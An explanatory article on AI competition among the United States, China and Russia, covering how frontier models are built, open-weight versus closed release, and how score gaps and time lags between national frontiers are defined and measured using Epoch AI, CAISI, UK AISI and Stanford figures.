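# AI competition among the United States, China and Russia, and how one company's progress narrows a national gap

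## The companies and countries that build the most capable AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about law or chemistry, read documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Fairly few companies build frontier models, and nearly all of the leading ones are based in the United States or China. Russian companies also build general-purpose models, but these are some way behind. Newspapers and governments follow all these companies' releases much as they would follow a contest between states.

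### How a developer makes a frontier model

Nearly every frontier model is a large language model, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the parameters, or weights) and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model that its developer presents as small, has 552 billion weights, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Inputs and outputs come in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish, so making a model means finding good values for the weights.

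Most of the work happens in pretraining. The developer gathers trillions of tokens of text and computer code and has the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change to every weight would have made the correct tokens more likely, then makes those changes. The weights come to reflect the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry, without anyone programming them in, because this improves the predictions.

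Building the most capable AI takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An AI chip sold in 2023 by Nvidia, the main American designer of such chips, can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a single chip would need nearly 500 years. Ten thousand of them would need about 17 days, and frontier developers now train on a larger scale.

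Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Alibaba puts both the total and the active number of weights in its model names, so Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese models, found that many Chinese developers favour the design because it makes a model faster to train and to use when chips are scarce.

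A pretrained model only continues text. To make it follow instructions, developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They first train it on examples of good answers. The model then attempts tasks many times, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Post-training can change a model a lot. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and a further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives scores for both versions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work with a computer's command line, and from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic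 questions. The extra training took about three months and seems to have improved the model's ability to complete tasks far more than its knowledge. A company can therefore move a long way up the rankings without pretraining a new model.

The developer also needs chips to run the model for its users, because the model performs roughly two operations per active weight for every token it reads or writes. Developers usually charge by the token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). Franzen lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output.

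### Open-weight and closed models

Training produces a large file of weights, and the developer decides who may have it. If the developer keeps the file private, the model is closed, and outsiders can use it only by sending requests to the developer's service, either through an app or from their own software through a programming interface (API). If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and alter it. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that many people reserve the term "open-source" for models whose developers also share the training data and training code. Few developers do this, so people who download an open-weight model usually don't get the data and code used to make it, though they can still train it further.

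A closed developer keeps control over how people use its model. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which is open to all customers, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This works only because every request passes through a service that Anthropic can monitor and restrict. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can run the model without the filters the developer applies in its own service.

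In December 2026, DeepSeek, the Hangzhou startup that made Chinese open-weight models famous, published a policy that judges downloadable models separately from its online service. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how the company will test candidates for publication without the service's safeguards and compare them with existing models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model, but one that matches or beats it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. At the highest tier, DeepSeek will withhold the weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

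The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open-weight, but this reflects company practice, which has changed before. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, published the weights of its Llama models, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese developers started by building on them. Meta now offers its newest model, Muse Wonder, through its own API. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. The chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Chinese researchers see open release as a way to earn credibility abroad, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and the success of models with permissive licences has put pressure on rivals to follow.

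A model can also be closed at launch and opened later. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day it announced the model, and planned to publish the weights a week and a half later, on 4 November.

### Who builds the leading models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, writes that the frontier in the United States "is largely a contest among just three companies": Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI exist mainly to build models, while Google began in internet search and funds its models from a much larger business. All three released new top models within three weeks of one another this autumn. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon, which it considers its strongest model, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). It opened the model to developers and the public on 10 November, the day after Anthropic's release (Kavukcuoglu,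 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). OpenAI followed a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Each company also sells cheaper models. Google released two in November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update*).

Two other American companies, Meta and SpaceXAI, are close behind. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the model of that name as a leader at personal and professional tasks. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, makes the Grok models (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia also build models but do not compete for the top places.

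China's developers are harder to list. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen organisations that release powerful open-weight models, and Gul says dozens of companies have competitive ones. Their origins vary more than those of the American companies. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Gul calls these two and Moonshot "minor players", which may be true of their size but is hardly true of their models. The Associated Press surveyed China's most important models in September, in a story that ABC News ran as *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), and three of the four companies it picked were DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The fourth was Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud company, which can afford to maintain models in many sizes, while the startups concentrate on one flagship.

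The main businesses of other Chinese developers have no obvious link to AI research. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo model in 2025. Within a year, MiMo models handled nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models. Meituan, a food delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. The model reached OpenRouter's top three that month. Gul treats this release as Meituan's entry into the field, but an earlier LongCat model was already in the Stanford study's table of the best open-weight models in December 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has its own family of models and is best known abroad for Seedance, which generates video and so falls outside the definition of a frontier model. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and StepFun also maintain model families.

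Any such list goes out of date quickly. According to its own records, DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April, the finished V4-Pro in August, the smaller V4.1-Flash in September and an update to V4.1-Flash in October.

| Country | Developer | Recent top model | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Willison |
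| United States | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Kavukcuoglu |
| United States | Meta | Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Meta |
| United States | xAI (SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | SiliconANGLE |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Franzen |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | ABC News |
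| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 (preview) | ABC News |
| China | MiniMax | M4 | 4 December 2026 | TechNode |
| China | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | by October 2026 | Franzen |
| China | Meituan | LongCat 2.0 | June 2026 | Gul |

Alibaba has since started a new generation with the small Qwen4-35B-A3B, which it published on 4 December.

The main developers in Russia are Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, the country's largest search company, which makes the YandexGPT models. Neither company had a model among the 25 in the Stanford table.

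### How a company's model becomes a country's

Companies train and sell AI models, but public comparisons of progress are made by country. The Associated Press story had a headline about China closing the technology gap with the United States, and most of its evidence was product releases by four firms. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, had released newer models. The reporters took this as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", although it showed only that one Chinese company's model had been overtaken.

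China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT in September as examples of systems that hostile forces could use to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The US government has accused China's developers of "industrial-scale distillation", meaning training their models to imitate the capabilities of American ones. US senators called for ByteDance's Seedance model to be shut down after a clip it generated of two Hollywood actors fighting spread online.

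A model is usually called American or Chinese according to where its developer has its headquarters. The Stanford table follows this rule, listing each model's laboratory and the laboratory's country. The rule is sensible because a company's home government can regulate the company, subsidise it or forbid it to sell abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that Chinese state support played a substantial part in the rise of open-weight models in China.

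Classifying models by company headquarters is a convention, and other rules would sort some models differently. Gemini counts as American even though Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. A Chinese company that trains on Nvidia's chips relies on American hardware, although Meituan did not use such hardware for LongCat 2.0. Altered copies of open-weight models are even harder to classify. Another chart in the Stanford study assigns them the nationality of the original model, so a version of Alibaba's Qwen made in Berlin or Chicago counts as Chinese. By that rule, 63% of the new altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were Chinese in September 2025. Under the headquarters rule, many of the same models could instead be assigned to the countries where people had altered Qwen.

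## What a gap between countries means

Once each model is assigned to a country, we can describe the gap between two countries, but people mean different things by "gap". Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) a day later. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (2026). A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), reviewed the early test results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and concluded that Chinese models had not caught up and were not on course to. Part of the disagreement was about which tests to trust, but "gap" can also refer to several quantities, which can move in opposite directions.

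### Score gap and time lag

Let F_c(t) be the highest capability, on some agreed scale, that any developer in country c has reached by date t. This is the country's national frontier. Only the best model counts towards it, and it never falls, because a country cannot un-make a model. For a leading country A and a following country B, there are two ways to state the distance:

- The score gap at date t is F_A(t) − F_B(t).
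- The time lag at date t is t minus the earliest date at which F_A had reached F_B(t).

On a chart of two countries' scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the curves and the lag is the horizontal distance. In an invented example, country A scored 100 in January of year 1.

| Date | F_A | F_B | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, year 1 | 103 | 100 | 3 | 6 months |
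| January, year 2 | 106 | 103 | 3 | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 109 | 106 | 3 | 6 months |
| January, year 3 | 116 | 109 | 7 | 6 months |
| July, year 3 | 123 | 116 | 7 | 6 months |
| January, year 4 | 130 | 123 | 7 | 6 months |

Country A gains 6 points a year until July of year 2 and 14 points a year after that. Country B reaches each of A's scores six months later. This lag stays constant, but the score gap grows from 3 points to 7.

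The two speeds come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. The frontier rose by 6 points a year for the older kind of model. It has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A six-month lag therefore equaled about 3 points in 2023 and equals about 7 now. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was referring to this change in *On Kimi K3* when he wrote that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

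If the leader advances at a steady rate, the lag is the score gap divided by that rate. For quantities that grow by a constant percentage, *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl, 1987) calculates the lag as the logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, divided by the growth rate. In one of its examples, men's wages in 1976 were 37% higher than women's. Men had earned the women's 1976 wage in 1969, so the lag was seven years. With faster growth, the same 37% gap would have meant a shorter lag.

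The lag in years and the gap in capability can move in opposite directions. *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag* (Koenig, 1992) describes a hypothetical country whose technology doubles in capability every five years and a follower whose technology doubles every three and a third years. Between 1970 and 1990, the follower's lag falls from 20 years to 10, while the gap in capability grows from 15 units to 192.

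Real frontiers move in steps because developers release a model every few weeks or months, so a follower's model rarely matches an old score exactly. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3. The best American score had risen from 156.2 with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February to 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. By the definition above, the lag on K3's release date was 4.4 months, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months. scaling01 reports both figures but prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's releases, which put the lag at 6.1 months. K3 was about 5 points behind when it was released, since Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5.

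A measure of the gap also has to specify whether a near-tie counts as catching up. Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models in early 2026 and found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months if a statistical tie counted, and six months if they had to score higher outright.

The lag can lengthen by at most one month per month, however fast A advances, because F_B never falls. But it can shorten by many months in a day if one developer in B releases something good enough.

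### Four ways to close a gap

"Closing the gap" can mean that the follower's lag behind the leader is getting shorter, or that the follower has caught up or gone ahead. People also use the phrase when the follower is only keeping pace. This is an easy mistake to make while progress is speeding up, because a follower with a constant lag also speeds up, and its releases look more and more impressive. The phrase is also used when the follower has reached an ability that matters in itself, regardless of where the leader is.

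Any one of these can be true without the other three. The table shows four hypothetical years. In each, a model must score 150 to do something important, and B starts the year below that score.

| Lag in January | Shortest lag that year | Lag in December | B's score in December | What B has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 months | 8 months | 130 | Shortened the lag |
| 3 months | 0 (in March) | 8 months | 140 | Drawn level, briefly |
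| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 140 | Kept pace |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 152 | Passed the threshold |

In the second row, B catches up with A in March and then releases little of note, while A keeps advancing. A journalist could truthfully report in March that B had caught up, but by December B would be further behind than at the start of the year.

Kimi K3 comes close to the last row in one field, hacking. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, ran it through a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Though far behind on average, K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two institutes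 concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. The test was easier than a real break-in, since nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Even so, it matters little to the owner of such a network that American models finish more often.

Thresholds also matter in ordinary work. A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* (2026), a study on the forum LessWrong, reports sometimes choosing a small open-weight model over a much stronger closed one. The weaker model needs close supervision, which keeps the programmer familiar with the code.

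As evidence that the lead had been "erased", Axios cited K3's first place in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and its place above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general ranking. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. These results support a shorter lag overall and no lag in front-end coding, which is less than the headline claimed.

### Looking back and looking ahead

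The time lag defined here is backward-looking. It is the age of the American achievement that the best Chinese model has now matched. Governments and companies often care more about the forward-looking lag, which is how long B will take to match what A has today. In symbols, it is the earliest date u at which F_B(u) reaches F_A(t), minus t. This lag is always a forecast. It equals the backward-looking lag if B keeps repeating A's path at a fixed delay, but otherwise the two can differ a lot.

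scaling01 estimated both. The backward-looking lag was the 4.4 to 5.3 months already given. For the forward-looking one, the target was Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced on 7 April and gave only to selected organisations. China would match it 8.6 months after that date if Moonshot stayed on its own trend, and 11 months after it if one projected the Chinese frontier as a whole. More than three of those months had passed by the time K3 appeared. The forecast also relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on trends continuing, so it deserves a good deal less trust than the backward figure.

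Once a rival has closed a gap, the gap can be dated to either the leader's release or the follower's. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several tests on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models* assigns this gap to January, the date of the follower's release. Using the leader's release date would make recent gaps look too small, because the only recent leads that rivals have already closed are the short ones.

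Catching a leader that is still improving takes longer than reaching its present score. In January of year 4 in the first table, A has 130 points and B has 123. Suppose A keeps gaining 14 points a year and B speeds up to 21. B reaches A's present score in four months but catches A only after a year, when both have 144 points. If B stays at 14 points a year, it reaches 130 in six months but never catches A.

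### Unreleased models and scarce chips

F_c(t) covers every model a developer has made, but outsiders can score only the models they can use. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. The general public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

A lag calculated from public releases is accurate only if developers in both countries hold their models back for the same length of time. If American companies keep their best models private for five months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag is four months longer than the calculated one. Epoch AI gives safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding models back, and warns that these delays may make its estimates of the gap between open and closed models too low.

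The follower can appear to lead if the leader stops releasing its best models. In the invented series, A's developers publish nothing after January of year 4 but keep improving their private models by 14 points a year. In July B releases a model that scores 130, and the countries look level. By the following January B has reached 137 and appears to lead by seven points, but A has an unreleased model that scores 144, so B is still six months behind.

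The definition also gives an odd result in July, when the public scores are equal but the lag is still six months because A's model is six months old. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China avoids this by counting from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. Here, that method would give a lag of zero.

Whether to count the hidden model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company may already be using the model for its own research, and its government could ask for access. The model makes no difference to a customer choosing a product.

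F_c(t) also doesn't depend on how many people a developer can serve with its best model. Two countries with equal frontiers may therefore differ enormously in how many copies they can run at once, and how fast. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips, an older design for the Chinese market, for a single installation of Kimi K3. Demand soon exceeded the company's supply, and it put subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (2026). Other companies could then offer the model themselves because Moonshot had published the weights.

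Diffusion, meaning the adoption of AI across an economy or an army, is a separate matter. An American company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers increases the use of AI in the United States but does not advance the American frontier.

### Hard cases of nationality

Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Doina Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained its K3 model on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell generation. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a similar case within China, citing an American official who said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia.

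The headquarters rule makes both companies' models Chinese, which seems right, because Chinese engineers designed them and Chinese companies decide who may have them. But the rule measures what Chinese developers have done with foreign hardware, and they could easily lose access to some of it. In August, the business magazine Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) described training abroad and running the model at home as a common compromise, and renting chips overseas as mostly legal. By November the US commerce department had tightened the rules on such remote access, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). The best model that a Chinese company has trained on Chinese chips, such as Meituan's LongCat 2.0, is a better guide to what China could do on its own.

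Suppose a Russian company downloads a Chinese model, trains it a little further on Russian text and sells it under a new name. If models are classified by the developer's headquarters, this one is Russian, and Russia's frontier jumps to roughly the Chinese level. If they are classified by the origin of their weights, as the Stanford study classified altered copies, Russia's frontier does not move. Classifying by headquarters correctly reflects what Russian customers and the Russian army can use, but it greatly overstates what Russian developers could build if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. It would also let almost any country match the best open-weight model by downloading it, so a national frontier would mean very little. It seems better to count only models that a country's own developers have pretrained, and to report separately the best model available to people there.

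Suppose B's best developer, at 123 points, moves its head office to A, and the next-best developer in B is at 116. F_B stays at 123 because a frontier never falls, so it overstates what the companies still in B have achieved until one of them passes 123. Reassigning the company's old models to A would be worse, because the history of the lag would change whenever a company moved.

A country's rank in AI can depend on how a laboratory is assigned to a country. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind as both American and British in its comparison of the United States and China, but as only American in its later comparison of open and closed models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the world on Epoch's index from 18 November to 11 December 2025. If laboratories are assigned by head office, Britain led that index for about three weeks.

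**A follower can be ahead in video and behind in hacking.** F_c(t) then has no single value, because each ability has its own frontier and its own lag. Kimi K3 is a real example in coding and mathematics. It scored 1,679 in a front-end coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631, and was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, it got about 39% right, while some American models came close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* (2026).

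Lags measured in months also vary by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with four months on the general index earlier in the year. An overall index combines such differences into one number, and the weight it gives each subject can determine which country ranks higher. A bank worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking lag alone, but that lag would not help a film studio choose a video generator.

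## How far Chinese models trail American ones

A widely quoted Stanford University figure put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. On 1 May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's new flagship was about eight months behind. Both figures are calculated correctly, and they describe models released within weeks of each other. Measurements in months are the better guide, and most of those from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months.

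### The record since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the longest record of the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that every model to top the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It estimates all other scores from test results and revises them as more results arrive, so DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.6 in one version of the table and 146.5 in a later one. The margins of error are wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scores 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159.

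In its 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four or six months, depending on how it treated ties. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch's table for the year are Chinese. The average score gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent American rate, which fits the six-month figure better than the four-month one.

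Epoch's scores also show how the lag changed from one Chinese release to the next. Each lag in this table starts on the day an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | Best American score that day | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 147.4 | 1.6 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 months |
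| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 157.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 months |

The first lag is shorter than the four-month minimum in Epoch's own analysis, so it should not carry much weight. The last row uses a later revision of the scores than the other rows do.

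Kimi K2.6 beat GLM-5.1 by only 1.7 points, well within the margin of error, but it cut the lag from 8.4 months to 5.0. The best American score had stayed close to 150 from August 2025 until November, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. A Chinese developer therefore needed only a small improvement to go from matching August's best model to matching November's. Lags from this period are too uncertain to quote to the nearest month.

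### How CAISI scores a model

In April 2026 CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five subjects (CAISI 2026). Two were held-out tests, whose questions are not public: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
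|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
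| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | CAISI's overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the overall score with the simplest version of item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and it estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

1. Every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, both on the same scale.
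2. The probability that the model solves the task is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If capability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If capability is two units higher, p is 88%, and if it is two units lower, p is 12%.
3. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), which works out as e^(θ − δ).
4. When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The difficulty cancels out, so the ratio is the same for every task.
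5. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, and gave each of the five subjects equal weight.
6. CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in the Elo ratings of chess players.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

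The gap in success rates between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. On a harder task the chances might be 10% and 61%, and on an easy one 97% and 99.8%.

Several of the percentages in the table are close together despite the 14-fold difference in odds, because a test mixes tasks of different difficulty, which shrinks the difference between averages. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of task, which DeepSeek's model solves 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve about 12%, 93% and 99.9% of them, for an average of 69%. The averages alone would make the models look much closer than they are.

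A weakness of the method is that it gives each model a single capability value, θ. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics tests and in FrontierScience, but was far behind it in hacking and abstract puzzles. A single θ cannot represent both results, so the model's overall score of 800 is a compromise between them.

CAISI converted the score into a time lag by looking for an older American model of similar capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

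Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months. The fall in the overall lag from eight months to six may be partly due to the choice of tests. The July results include no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had one of its worst scores.

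### Hacking

Governments have tested hacking more closely than any other ability, because they want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as dangerous as today's best closed ones. The main British study, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), estimates that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trail the frontier by four to seven months. The institute had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

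In the first of the study's two parts, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months before. In the second part, the models attacked the simulated company network that the two governments later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

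DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network than the headline range of four to seven months suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model even when it was new. The headline range describes the best open-weight model at a given time, which is the right measure of a national frontier, but other Chinese developers were further behind. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also expects that its set-up slightly underestimated open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

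All the American models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its four-to-seven-month figure could not predict how soon an open-weight model would match those gains.

Kimi K3 scored far below the leading American models on a test of exploiting software flaws. UK AISI and CAISI ran it on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns points for every stage it reaches. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32.2% and 24.4%. The American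 models reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target machine, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 reached it in none.

The joint assessment gives no lag in months for Kimi K3. Its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based only on this one test, so the margin of error is larger than for other models. Small differences on ExploitBench also deserve some caution, because GLM-5.2 had a different score, 21.4%, in CAISI's own report earlier that month. That concern doesn't extend to a difference of 44 percentage points.

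### The small percentages

The 2.7% comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes the figure and the survey's conclusion that the performance gap had "effectively closed". The figure compares the scores of the best American model (1,503 points) and the best Chinese one (1,464) on a leaderboard of user preferences. Visitors to the leaderboard's website ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they like better. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which work like CAISI's except that the difference in points gives the odds of winning a vote.

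A lead of 39 points means odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The survey was right to call this lead small. But the 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, which is an arbitrary number because an Elo scale has no natural zero. If the website had started all its ratings 1,000 points lower, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4%. If it had started them 1,000 points higher, the gap would be 1.6%. In both cases, users would still prefer the American model 56% of the time. The same calculation makes GPT-5.5 57.5% better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, but that percentage is just as arbitrary.

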